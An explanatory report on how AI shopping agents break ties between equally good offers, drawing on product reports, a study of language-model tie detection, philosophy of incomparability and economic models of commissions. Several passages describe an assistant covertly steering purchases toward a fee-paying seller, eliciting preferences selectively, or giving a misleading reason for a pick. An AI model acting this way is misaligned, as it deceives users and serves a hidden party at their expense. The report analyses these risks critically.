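# How an AI's choice between equally good options can serve someone other than its user

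## An assistant choosing between equal options, and whom it works for

An AI assistant that recommends or buys things often has two or more options that suit its user about equally well. The tie-break rule is whatever settles the choice, such as an instruction, a tendency from training, the order of a list, or chance. It can send business to the company that runs the assistant, or to a firm that pays that company, without giving the user a bad result. Competition authorities encountered an older version of this problem in search engines and online marketplaces that rank their owner's products alongside rivals' products.

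In an invented case, a user tells an assistant to buy one model of kettle, which two shops, Alder and Birch, stock. Both charge $40, deliver on Thursday, and take returns on the same terms. Alder pays the company behind the assistant $2 for every sale the assistant brings in, and Birch pays nothing. The assistant buys from Alder, which earns the company $2 and leaves the user exactly as well off as buying from Birch would have.

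### Assistants that answer and agents that buy

The assistant is built on a language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it already has. A company trains the model on a very large body of writing and then on conversations, so that its continuations read as replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls the model in this role "the assistant" and notes that people sometimes use the word "agent" when it works with more autonomy. In practice the difference comes mostly from tools. A tool is another program, such as a browser or a payment service, that the model can call by writing a message to it. The tool's result comes back as more text, and the model continues from there. An assistant with a browser and a way to pay can place an order with a shop, while one without tools can only name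 the shop.

The choice matters more when an agent makes the purchase than when it only recommends a product. A user who gets a recommendation still has to buy the kettle, and before doing so may come across Birch's listing or remember a bad experience with Alder. An agent that buys the kettle removes most of those chances to reconsider, and the user may never see the shop it passed over.

Agents of this sort are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for Pro subscribers and opened them to Plus subscribers on December 2 at no extra cost, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). Dots sometimes act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a Dot that notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In such a case, the agent decides that there is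 a choice to make and which providers to consider. OpenAI released a digital wallet for payment in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products and decide what to buy.

Meta's competing agent, Muse, came out in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026, and six weeks later more than 10 million people had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*), even though most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). Basic use is free, but Meta's chief executive told analysts that the company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This fee resembles Alder's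 $2. It would create the same conflict as in the kettle example if only some sellers paid it or some paid more, because Meta would then gain by preferring one seller to another at the same price. A fee that was the same for every seller would not give Meta that incentive.

Both companies require the user to approve payment. Muse goes on comparing products after the user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs its own approval, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet users review the items and the total, pick a card and confirm with a face or fingerprint scan. These checks are good at catching the wrong kettle or the wrong sum, but they do much less about the choice of shop. A user looking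 at the right kettle for $40 has no reason to refuse, and Steele's list of things the user reviews does not include the shops that the agent turned down. Users may also come to check less carefully, since OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time and its Model Spec warns that too many trivial confirmations teach people to approve everything.

### The parties, and the one the user does not know about

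The user is the person who gives the assistant its task. The deployer is the company that offers the assistant in a product, and the developer is the company that trained the model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a travel site that builds its booking assistant on another company's model is only a deployer. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for a business that builds on its models, which this report calls a deployer.) Everyone else with a stake is a third party, which in the kettle case means Alder and Birch.

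A principal is a party that an AI acts for or whose interests its choices serve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word in Claude's published constitution for three parties: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Alder is not one of these three, but it is a principal under the first, wider definition if the choice of shop serves its interests.

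OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. It also acknowledges that users may not know the higher-ranking messages exist, and that users' goals may differ from the deployer's.

A hidden principal is a party whose interests shape the AI's choice without the user being told. Alder's fee alone does not create one. If the assistant would have chosen Alder anyway, because it takes shops in alphabetical order, the $2 did not affect the choice. If the order screen shows the line "Alder pays us $2 for this sale", the deployer's interest may well have decided the choice, but it is not hidden. Intent is not required either, because an unplanned bias can serve a party as well as a written instruction can. If the fee did tip the choice and the user was not told, the deployer, which gets the $2, and Alder, which gets the sale, are both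 hidden principals.

Few general duties prevent an assistant from favoring someone other than its user when it chooses between equal options. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational agent owes its user no fiduciary duty, the duty of a trustee or guardian to act in another person's best interest, so it could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge. The paper makes this argument about what the rules permit and does not report any product doing it.

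### Where an interest can enter

**Training** comes earliest. People or programs score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If the scores reward anything besides benefit to the user, such as completed sales, the model can learn to favor it without any written instruction that someone could find. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) examines this problem for engagement, meaning the time and attention users give a product. It concludes that people in prolonged use cannot reliably tell whether the replies serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them there. A preference for one of two identical offers should be even harder to notice, because the user loses no time.

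OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal of its own, and the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this rule as a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue. The same article concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, so the commitment covers what OpenAI is trying to do, not everything the model may have learned. In the rule's worked example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading to a paid plan. This is an easier case than the kettle because the free plan serves that user better.

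**The deployer's instructions** are text that the model receives along with the user's request. A single line, such as "where price and delivery are equal, buy from Alder," could decide where the assistant buys the kettle. The Model Spec gives deployers wide latitude to write such instructions. In one of its examples, the assistant for a shop called Acme is told not to bring up other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's products. Few customers would be misled by that, because they know whose shop they are in. Users of a general shopping assistant have no such cue. In another example, a deployer tells the model to argue one side of a political question, and OpenAI remarks that the user may not be aware of the change. Deployers can also keep their instructions confidential, in which case the assistant should decline to reveal them but should not lie about them.

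OpenAI has committed never to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself. It is unclear whether that would rule out the line about Alder, because when two offers are equal, naming either one is objectively fine.

A set of shopping instructions has apparently become public. Profound, a firm that sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, says it pulled the file from Muse in September 2026. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contents. The agent is to save the shopper money, drop listings priced far above or below the normal range, and prefer brands that sell direct over resellers. It is "imperative" that the top five products come from well-known merchants or websites. This is a single document from a company with something to sell, and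 it may have changed since. No rule in Rijo's account mentions payment. Still, the file illustrates how much a few sentences can settle before a shopper types anything. If Alder is a household name and Birch opened last year, the rule about well-known merchants already settles the choice of kettle in Alder's favor.

The list of options can decide the outcome before the model chooses. Albu reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026) that Shopify has opened the stores on its platform to Muse, while Amazon has blocked the agent from its site. On the open web, Muse looks at no more than three merchants' sites per request by default. If Birch is the fourth, the model finds only one shop with the right kettle and buys there, without ever facing a tie.

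It is therefore useful to know who supplies the list, but that does not predict which products the assistant will pick. Profound ran 50 prompts from one retail category through a single Muse account, a sample it calls small and exploratory. On a typical prompt, Meta's own catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, and the web search found four products at two merchants. About 95% of the candidates were Meta's, yet four of the six products Muse showed usually came from the web. The catalogue has a different advantage, since only its products can go through checkout inside the chat.

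When the request is vaguer, the assistant's questions also affect which products it lists. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a simulation with synthetic shoppers. A platform that profits from one product can have its assistant ask about the attribute on which that product excels. If the sponsor's kettle is fast but loud, the assistant can ask whether a fast boil matters. The user truthfully says yes but never gets to mention caring more about noise. The recommender can then follow the evidence faithfully and still recommend the sponsor's kettle.

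### How a tie-break differs from a lie, an advertisement and bad advice

Changing one detail of the kettle case makes it a more familiar problem. If the assistant says Birch has sold out when it has not, that is a lie, and anyone can check it on Birch's website. If Alder charges $46 and the assistant buys there anyway, it has made a worse recommendation, and a price comparison will reveal the $6 difference. If Alder appears in a box marked "sponsored", the user can see that it is an advertisement and give it less weight. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that clearly labelled ads like this have been the common pattern in AI assistants so far, and found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

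The original case has nothing comparable to point to. Every sentence the assistant wrote was true, the user lost no money, and there was no advertisement to label.

This can come close to lying, though, when the user asks, "Why Alder?" If the $2 decided it, an honest answer has to mention the $2. "It looked like the best option" would be false, though the falsehood might be unintentional if another program had sorted the shops by fee before passing them to the model.

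A real case close to the kettle example is Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 to let people buy from certain merchants inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that merchants paid a small fee on completed purchases, that the fee did not influence product results, and that those results were "organic and unsponsored". It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, the ranking took account of availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, "and whether Instant Checkout is enabled". A ranking can favour merchants who pay a fee without counting the fee itself, if it counts a feature that only those merchants have. OpenAI gave a reasonable justification for counting this feature, which was that buying without leaving the chat is convenient. The company soon moved away from Instant Checkout, according to Inquisitr's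 *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). How often the checkout factor decided between otherwise equal merchants is not public.

### Why a single pick settles nothing

A deployer can always give a decent reason why its assistant chose Alder, such as that Alder is a known name, that its checkout is quicker, or that the assistant had to choose one of them. It could have defended Birch equally well. The defence may be sincere, but because it fits either choice, an outsider can't learn from it why the assistant made this one. Rijo makes much the same point about the Muse file, saying that no single rule in it is unusual and that most are choices a person stocking a department store's shelves would also make. Muse, however, applies them to every shopper on every request.

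So any favour can be detected only by counting the assistant's choices. If a fair coin settled ties between the two shops, Alder would win half the time, and would win ten in a row about once in a thousand. A smaller bias takes much longer to detect. If Alder were picked 55 times in 100, it would take roughly 400 purchases to distinguish the bias from luck. Even a lopsided count shows only that something favours Alder, which could be the fee or the alphabetical order of the shops' names.

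Few people can count how often the assistant picks each kettle. The user buys a kettle only every few years and so sees too few picks. Birch can see that its sales are down, but not which comparisons it lost. The deployer has the complete record of picks, and it also collects the $2.

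## When two options count as equally good

Anyone counting an assistant's picks must first decide which purchases were ties. This was easy in the kettle case, because the two offers matched in every respect the user cared about. Real offers seldom do, and people use "tie" for four different situations.

Exact equality is the simplest, and Alder's and Birch's $40 kettles are an example of it.

If Birch instead charges $40.30, its offer is worse by 30 cents, but an assistant may reasonably ignore so small a difference. The largest difference the assistant ignores is its tolerance, written δ. If δ is 50 cents, these two offers are a near-tie.

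Options can also differ in ways nobody has measured. Suppose the assistant compared Alder and Birch only on price, delivery date and returns, and found a tie, but one Birch parcel in ten arrives dented. If the user would have paid a dollar more to avoid the dents, Alder was the better shop for that user.

Finally, two options can be good in such different ways that no common scale ranks them. For example, an assistant finds a week's walking in the mountains and a week by the sea, each for $1,200. The user reads everything about both and still thinks neither is better, but it would be a mistake to call them equally good.

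### Picking and choosing

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) is the classic account of what people do when they have no reason to prefer one option. On their definition, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent and take something anyway. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take a particular one, and it is not irrational to take one anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking has big advantages because it is easier and simpler than choosing. Picking can make sense even when reasons exist but are not worth the trouble of finding, as when a traveler books one of several decent hotels without comparing them closely. Much of a shopping agent's appeal is that it takes over such decisions.

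A pick still has a cause. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes what happens when reasons fail to single out an option: the person falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. The shopper takes the can nearest her right hand. (Stone treats tossing a coin as something different from picking.)

When an assistant picks between options that are equally good for the user, the deployer may still have a reason to prefer one. If the assistant bought from Alder because of the $2 fee, the purchase was a choice based on the deployer's preferences, even though it was only a pick with respect to the user's. The nearest equivalent in the supermarket is the manager who decides which cans to put at hand height.

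### A dollar off as a test

One way to find out whether two options are equally good is to improve one of them slightly and see whether it wins. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the reasoning behind this the Small Improvement Argument. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she sets it out roughly as follows, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
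3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because equally good things can replace each other in any comparison. If A and B were equally good, replacing A with B in line 2 would give "A+ is better than B", which contradicts line 3. Every line has to use the same standard of comparison, such as "good value for this user", because the improvement might count under one standard and not under another.

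Chang's example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, judged only by which tastes better to you right now, where you find that neither does. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. So the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty, although neither was tastier. A well-known version by the philosopher Joseph Raz compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. In Chang's *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on the subject, the small improvement is a ten-dollar raise for the clarinettist, which hardly seems enough to make music the better career. Related reasoning goes back at least to Leonard Savage, who used it in 1954 as a behavioral test to distinguish preference from indifference.

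Used this way, the test gives a clear result for the kettle. If Birch cut its price by a dollar, any user who cares only about price, delivery and returns should then buy from Birch, as we would expect if the offers were equal before.

The improvement also settles the near-tie, since a Birch price of $39.30 beats Alder's $40 by more than the 50-cent tolerance. A ten-cent discount would not have settled it. The improvement has to exceed the tolerance, or an ordinary near-tie will look like a deeper failure of comparison in the test. Chang makes the same allowance for taste. If one dollop of cream falls within the margin of error, Chang suggests adding a second and some cinnamon.

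Suppose a user can't decide between two holidays, one of which is in the mountains and costs $1,200. Taking a dollar off the mountain holiday wouldn't settle the choice, even though the user would rather pay $1,199 for it than $1,200. Taking off twenty dollars probably wouldn't either. If the two holidays had been equally good, any discount would have made the mountain holiday the better one, so they were not equally good, even though neither was better. Most people would choose the mountains at $600 off, which suggests that the two holidays can still be compared.

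Philosophers disagree about how the holidays compare. Andersson and Hsieh's *Incommensurable Values* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the main positions. One is that either one holiday is better or the two are equal, but the user can't tell which. Donald Regan objected to line 1 of the argument on this basis, saying that when a comparison is this difficult, nobody is entitled to rule out that one option is better. Another position is that "better" is vague, like "bald", and the holidays are a borderline case. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza 2008) holds that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. Raz thinks such options are incomparable, while Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

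She answers the objection from ignorance by saying that people have authority over some comparisons. If you have just tasted both desserts, you aren't missing some further fact about which tastes better to you. This is convincing for desserts but weaker for a choice between two holidays next month, because the user has been on neither and could easily be wrong about which they would enjoy more.

An assistant does not need to resolve the dispute, but what it should do differs between the positions. If the user is merely ignorant, the assistant can look up the rainfall or ask another question. If the holidays are on a par, more facts may never settle the matter. Chang thinks people can then commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. An assistant that quietly books the seaside resort because the resort pays a commission has taken that decision away from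 the user. If it had chosen between the kettles this way, it could at least say truthfully that they were equally good, but none of these positions justifies saying that about the holidays.

### How near-ties add up

If A exactly equals B and B exactly equals C, then A equals C, but the same isn't true of "no noticeable difference." Suppose Birch sells the kettle for $40.00 and pays the deployer no fee, Alder sells it for $40.40 and pays $2, and Cedar sells it for $40.80 and pays $3. With a tolerance of 50 cents, Alder is nearly tied with both Birch and Cedar, but Birch and Cedar are not nearly tied with each other because their prices differ by 80 cents.

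An assistant that compares the shops two at a time can follow its rule at every step and still go wrong, because the result depends on the order of the comparisons. If it starts with Birch and Alder, it finds a near-tie and chooses Alder because of the fee. It then compares Alder with Cedar, finds another near-tie, and moves to Cedar. The user pays 80 cents more than necessary, although the rule was meant to ignore differences of at most 50 cents. Had the assistant started with Birch and Cedar, it would have discarded Cedar and ended at Alder.

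If each option in a chain is within δ of the one before, then after *n* steps the last can be worse than the first by as much as *n* × δ. Suppose an agent reorders coffee every month and compares each new seller only with last month's. If δ is 50 cents, it could be paying $6 more per bag after a year, even though no single switch raised the price by more than 50 cents. Comparing every option with the best one available, instead of with the previous choice, keeps each purchase within δ of the best.

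Options that are good in different ways allow a similar slide, and a tolerance in dollars does not prevent it. Andersson and Hsieh describe someone who gives up a musical career for a legal one, then the legal career for a slightly worse musical one, and so on. Each switch seems permissible because neither career is better than the other, but the person ends up with a worse version of the career they started with. Similarly, if a $20 difference never decides between two holidays, an agent could swap the sea at $1,200 for the mountains at $1,220, and then the mountains for the sea at $1,240. The user would then have the original holiday for $40 more.

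The usual replies appeal to what a person does in choosing. John Broome thinks a person can end up worse off without being irrational if they have disowned their earlier choice. Others argue that people who commit to a career come to value it more, so the later offer is no longer as good to them. Neither defense applies to an agent that rebooks automatically for a user. Such an agent needs at least a record of the options it has already turned down.

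### Who decides how many ties there are

Suppose six shops sell the kettle, at $39.60, $39.95, $40.00, $40.25, $40.90 and $41.50, and are otherwise alike. An assistant that compares prices to the cent finds one cheapest shop and has no tie to break. One that rounds to the nearest dollar finds four shops tied at $40. One that treats anything within $2 of the cheapest as equal finds all six tied. The shops and their prices are the same in each case, but the tie-break rule goes from deciding nothing to deciding everything. (A wide tolerance can also cost the user money on each purchase.)

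Rounding prices to the nearest dollar avoids chains of near-ties because each shop falls into exactly one group. However, it separates $40.49 from $40.51, which differ by two cents, and groups $39.50 with $40.49, which differ by 99 cents.

Whether two options tie depends as much on the list of criteria as on the tolerance. An instruction such as "where price and delivery are equal, buy from Alder" leaves out every other criterion. If Birch accepts returns for 60 days and Alder for 14, the assistant still treats them as tied and buys from Alder. Adding a criterion can break a tie. When OpenAI counted whether a merchant offered Instant Checkout, that factor could separate merchants who were otherwise equal. An outsider reading such a ranking would see one merchant ahead on the criteria, not a tie.

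When options are good in different ways, the weight given to each quality can decide which option wins. Chang's *Introduction* illustrates this with two philosophers, Eunice and Janice, whose talent depends on originality, insight, clarity and more. There may be no single correct way to weigh these qualities, and Eunice can come out ahead on one reasonable weighting and Janice on another. Similarly, a travel assistant that scores holidays out of 100 can rank the mountains first by giving more weight to quiet, or the sea first by giving more weight to warmth. A deployer that prefers the seaside resort could choose weights that favour it and would need no tie-break rule.

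A deployer that sets the criteria, weights, rounding and tolerance also decides how often its tie-break rule applies. Readers can learn little from a report that an assistant favored a sponsor "only in ties" unless they know those settings.

### Whether language models notice ties

Often nobody has written a rule, and the language model has to detect that the user's preferences do not determine which option is better. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested how well four models do this: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since superseded all four.

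In the experiment closest to the kettle case, the researchers gave each model one person's ranking of 50 items, with some marked as tied, and asked whether a particular item was among the person's top *k*. They chose *k* so that the cutoff fell inside a tied group containing that item. For example, if three items share places four to six, the ranking doesn't determine which two belong in the top five. The right answer was "uncertain", which the prompt included as an option. In another version, the model had to list the top *k* and could either keep the tied group whole or break the tie to return exactly *k* items.

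| Model | Answered "uncertain" about a tied item | Kept the tied group whole in a list | Broke the tie in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each model answered about 30 questions of each type, so luck could explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude, but not the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

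Models that did not answer "uncertain" nearly always said the item was in the top *k*. When the researchers removed the "uncertain" option and asked for the list and then about the item, every model said yes at least 90% of the time. Asking about an item by name seems to make a model more likely to include it. If shopping assistants behave similarly, a user who asks whether Alder is among the five best shops will hear yes, and so will a user who asks about Birch. The published figures show how often each model broke a tie but not which tied items it dropped, so they are not evidence that any model favored a particular party.

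The models did worse when the information was missing and nobody had marked a tie. In one version, the prompt ranked dishes by how much a person likes them, starting with pizza and then sushi, and asked which of two pairs of dishes the person prefers. Suppose one pair contains the person's second and ninth favorites, and the other the fourth and fifth. The ranking doesn't show how much more the person likes one dish than another, so it can't settle the question. The person may well prefer one pair, so the missing information doesn't make the pairs equally good.

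All four models usually named the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had more than 20. The researchers classified 70% to 100% of each model's answers as applying this rule without saying so, and at most 17% as stating it as an assumption. Where the lists contained ties or gaps, the prompt invited the answer "can't decide", but no model gave it more than 20% of the time. The models were almost always right when one bundle was clearly better, so the task itself was not too hard for them. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a purchasing agent built on such models may do things its user never authorized and present them as what the user wanted.

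Giving the model the option to answer "not enough information" helps, but it can also lead the model to report ties that don't exist. In another task, the model received separate statements of a person's preferences between pairs of items, drawn from a set of 100, and had to work out whether the statements implied a ranking of two particular items. When they did not, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified this in at most 13% of cases without "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option, and in every case with it. But on a difficult set of pairs that the statements did rank, adding the option cut Claude's accuracy from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2 got only 17% of those pairs right even without the option, because it tended to stop searching too early and label the items incomparable.

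A model that misses a tie still picks one of the tied options, but nobody knows it made that choice. If it instead reports a tie that doesn't exist, the tie-break rule determines a choice that the user's own preferences had already settled.

Letting the models write and run code did not help with the missing information. They got every undecidable bundle and ranking question wrong because they built the same assumption into the program. An agent that saved and reused such a program would apply that hidden assumption to every later purchase.

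How often a model reports a tie also depends on whether the question allows that answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have produced a winner in each of those cases. The study covered the models' stated values, not shopping, but a purchase is also a forced choice because the order for the kettle has to go to one shop. The order history will show that the assistant bought from Alder, but not whether the model would have called the two shops equal.

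## What a tie-break is worth, and who pays for it

To work out what a tie-break is worth, give each option two numbers. Let u(i) be the value of option i to the user after paying for it, and let b(i) be what the sale brings the favoured party, for example the fee a deployer collects. An assistant that served only its user would ignore b. One that doesn't ignore it could follow any of these rules:

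1. Take the option with the highest u, and use b only if several options share that highest u exactly.
2. List every option whose u is within δ of the highest, and take the one on the list with the highest b.
3. Take the option with the highest u + λb, where λ is the weight given to a dollar for the favoured party against a dollar for the user.

The user's loss is the u of their best option minus the u of the option chosen. It is zero under the exact-tie rule and at most δ under the tolerance rule, which only allows options within δ of the best. Under the weighting rule, the user can lose up to λ times the gap in b between the two options. If i is the best option for the user and the assistant chose j, then u(j) + λb(j) must be at least u(i) + λb(i), so u(i) − u(j) is at most λ × (b(j) − b(i)).

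Take the three kettle shops again: Birch ($40.00, no fee), Alder ($40.40, $2 fee) and Cedar ($40.80, $3 fee).

| Rule | Shop chosen | User's loss | Most a user could lose at these fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ties only | Birch | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance, δ = 50 cents | Alder | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Weighting, λ = 0.1 | Birch | 0 | 30 cents |
| Weighting, λ = 0.3 | Alder | 40 cents | 90 cents |
| Weighting, λ = 0.5 | Cedar | 80 cents | $1.50 |

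Under the tolerance rule, only the order of the fees matters, not their size. If Alder paid one cent and Cedar nothing, the assistant would still buy from Alder, and the user would lose 40 cents so that the deployer could gain one. The weighting rule prevents this when λ is 1 or less, because a one-cent fee can then outweigh at most one cent of loss to the user. But it sets no fixed limit on that loss, so at λ = 0.5 a seller that pays $20 can win the sale with an offer nearly $10 worse. A deployer that wanted both protections could weigh the fees and also refuse any option more than δ below the best.

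All of these bounds apply to u as the assistant measures it, so they don't cover anything missing from its list of criteria.

### Three million purchases a month

Suppose an assistant handles 3 million near-tied purchases a month, each between a seller that pays the deployer 2 euros per sale and a seller that pays nothing. The tolerance is 20 cents, and the paying seller is the better one for the user in half of the purchases. (These figures are invented.)

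An assistant that ignored the fee would send each seller 1.5 million of the 3 million sales. Always favouring the seller that pays it moves the other 1.5 million to that seller and brings the deployer an extra 3 million euros a month in fees. Users lose at most 20 cents on each sale moved, or 300,000 euros a month in total, and about half that if the differences are spread evenly between zero and 20 cents. Someone who makes one such purchase a month loses at most 2.40 euros a year.

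The deployer therefore gains at least ten euros for every euro its users lose. Most of that money comes from the sellers. Say each seller earns 5 euros on a sale before any fee and would make 7.5 million euros a month without the arrangement. With it, the paying seller makes 3 million sales at 3 euros each after the fee, for a total of 9 million, which is 1.5 million more than before. The deployer collects 6 million. The seller that doesn't pay loses its entire 7.5 million, which equals the other two's gains combined.

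The paying seller also pays the fee on the 1.5 million sales it would have made anyway, which reduces its gain. With these numbers, it benefits from the deal only if it earns more than 4 euros per sale, twice the fee.

Its rival will probably outbid it before long. If the rival offers 2.01 euros, the tolerance rule gives it every near-tied sale, and the first seller then has a reason to offer 2.02. If prices stayed fixed, the bidding could continue until the fee approached 5 euros and the deployer was taking nearly all of the 15 million euros that the two sellers had earned between them. Users would still lose no more than 20 cents a purchase.

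### Why an indifferent buyer is cheap to influence

To get someone to give up an option, you normally have to make up for what they lose. A buyer who prefers Birch by $3 needs more than $3 to switch to Alder, one who prefers it by ten cents needs eleven cents, and one who is indifferent needs one cent. Likewise, an assistant that cares only about its user has a reason to turn down Alder whenever Alder is worse for the user, but it has no such reason in an exact tie.

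Contract theory, which studies how one party (the principal) can pay another (the agent) to act for it, usually assumes that an agent who is indifferent to an offer accepts it. For example, a contractor might be indifferent between doing a job for $500 and turning it down. If she refused, the firm could offer $500.01, so assuming that she accepts changes the price by at most a cent. Assuming that she refuses would leave the firm with no best offer, because she would accept any offer above $500, and the firm could always choose a slightly lower one.

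The same convention is standard in leader-follower (Stackelberg) games, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it and then does what is best for itself. When several replies are equally good for the follower, theorists usually assume it picks the one the leader likes most. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) says this approach dominates algorithmic game theory partly because it makes solutions easier to compute. It also cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that generalises the one-cent argument. For almost all payoffs, even if every tie goes against the leader, it can get as close as it likes to the result it would get if ties went its way, by adjusting its strategy slightly so that the follower is no longer indifferent.

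That theorem is about the leader's payoff. Bulinski and colleagues asked whether the leader's best strategy is equally secure, and often it isn't. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best strategy. It is either one action, to which the follower has only one best reply, or a random mixture of actions, which always leaves the follower tied between replies. At least one of those tied replies leaves the leader worse off. Roughly, a leader that mixes keeps shifting the odds in its own favour until the follower is just about to switch replies, so the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie. Airports and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols, and an attacker has no reason to break ties in the defender's favour.

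Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, drop the assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Their follower may choose any reply less than δ short of its best, and the leader plans for the worst of them. Under a mild condition, they show, this caution lowers the leader's payoff only by an amount proportional to δ, provided δ is small. A leader that doesn't plan for it can lose far more, because replies that are nearly equal for the follower may differ greatly for the leader. Shops are in this position, since a 20-cent difference to the user can decide an entire sale. A shop that can't count on winning the tie-break has to beat its rival by more than δ to be safe.

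### When commissions cancel out

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who is paid by sellers but also cares about the customer. Two sellers each offer one product, and only the adviser has information about which suits the customer. Each seller sets a commission, which it pays the adviser if its product sells, and then sets a price. The adviser loses an amount w when the customer buys the wrong product, where w could represent a fine, damage to the adviser's reputation, or concern for the customer.

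Let q be the probability, in the adviser's judgment, that product A is the right one. The adviser recommends A when q is at least

1/2 − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2w.

If w is $10 and A pays $2 more commission than B, the cutoff is 0.4, so the adviser recommends A to some customers whom B would probably suit better. If w is $2.50, the cutoff falls to 0.1. At q = 1/2, the products are equally likely to suit the customer, so even the smallest difference in commission decides the recommendation. This adviser follows the weighting rule, with a λ that grows as w shrinks.

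Steering does no harm when both products cost the same to make. The sellers then have equal reason to pay and offer equal commissions, so the cutoff stays at 1/2 and every customer gets the recommendation an unpaid adviser would have given. This holds however little the adviser cares about suitability. An adviser who cares less collects higher commissions, but they come out of the sellers' profits, since prices in the model already equal the full value customers expect from a recommended product.

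The result holds only if both sellers can pay commissions and customers understand how commissions affect advice, even though they can't see what is paid. An assistant's users may not know there are any commissions. And if only Alder has an arrangement with the deployer, nothing offsets Alder's fee.

In this model, disclosing commissions reduces them. Customers who see a seller raise its commission trust the recommendation less, so the seller has to lower its price. If sellers have equal costs, disclosure doesn't change the advice. If their costs differ, the lower-cost seller pays a higher commission and sells more, which is partly good because its product uses fewer resources. Disclosure cuts that seller's commission most, and can be less efficient than secrecy if the adviser already cares a lot about suitability.

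Evidence from a real market is also mixed. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied two policy changes that narrowed the commission gap between retirement products. Some shifts in demand looked like the effect of biased advice, while others were harder to explain.

### How fees get into prices

If prices stay fixed, users lose at most δ per purchase. But a seller that wins ties has a reason to raise its price. If Alder wins ties, both Alder and Birch charge $40, and the tolerance is 50 cents, Alder can raise its price to $40.50 and keep every sale. Birch gains nothing by pricing 30 cents below Alder, so it has less reason to cut its price at all.

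Suppose the two offers in the example with 3 million purchases differ only in price. The paying seller can then add 20 cents to the price of each of the 3 million sales, which costs users 600,000 euros a month. That is twice the earlier maximum, because the customers the seller would have won anyway now pay more too.

If Birch starts paying fees too, the tolerance no longer limits prices much. With Alder at $40.50, Birch can charge $41.00 and win by offering a larger fee. Alder can then charge $41.50 and offer a larger fee still. Every purchase is within 50 cents of the best offer available at the time, but the best offer keeps getting worse. The increases can't go on forever, since either shop could drop its fee, undercut the other by 51 cents and take every sale. Prices would probably rise and fall in cycles. A third shop that stayed at $40 would also stop the increases early, if the assistant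 included it in the comparison.

Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, find that commissions can raise prices even when every recommendation is correct. In their model, an intermediary knows how well each product suits each consumer and ranks the products by expected commission (the commission multiplied by the chance that the consumer buys). Consumers can't see commissions, and looking at a product takes some effort, so they look at the top-ranked product first. The sellers are alike, and in equilibrium they all choose the same price and commission, so the intermediary earns most by recommending whatever suits the consumer best.

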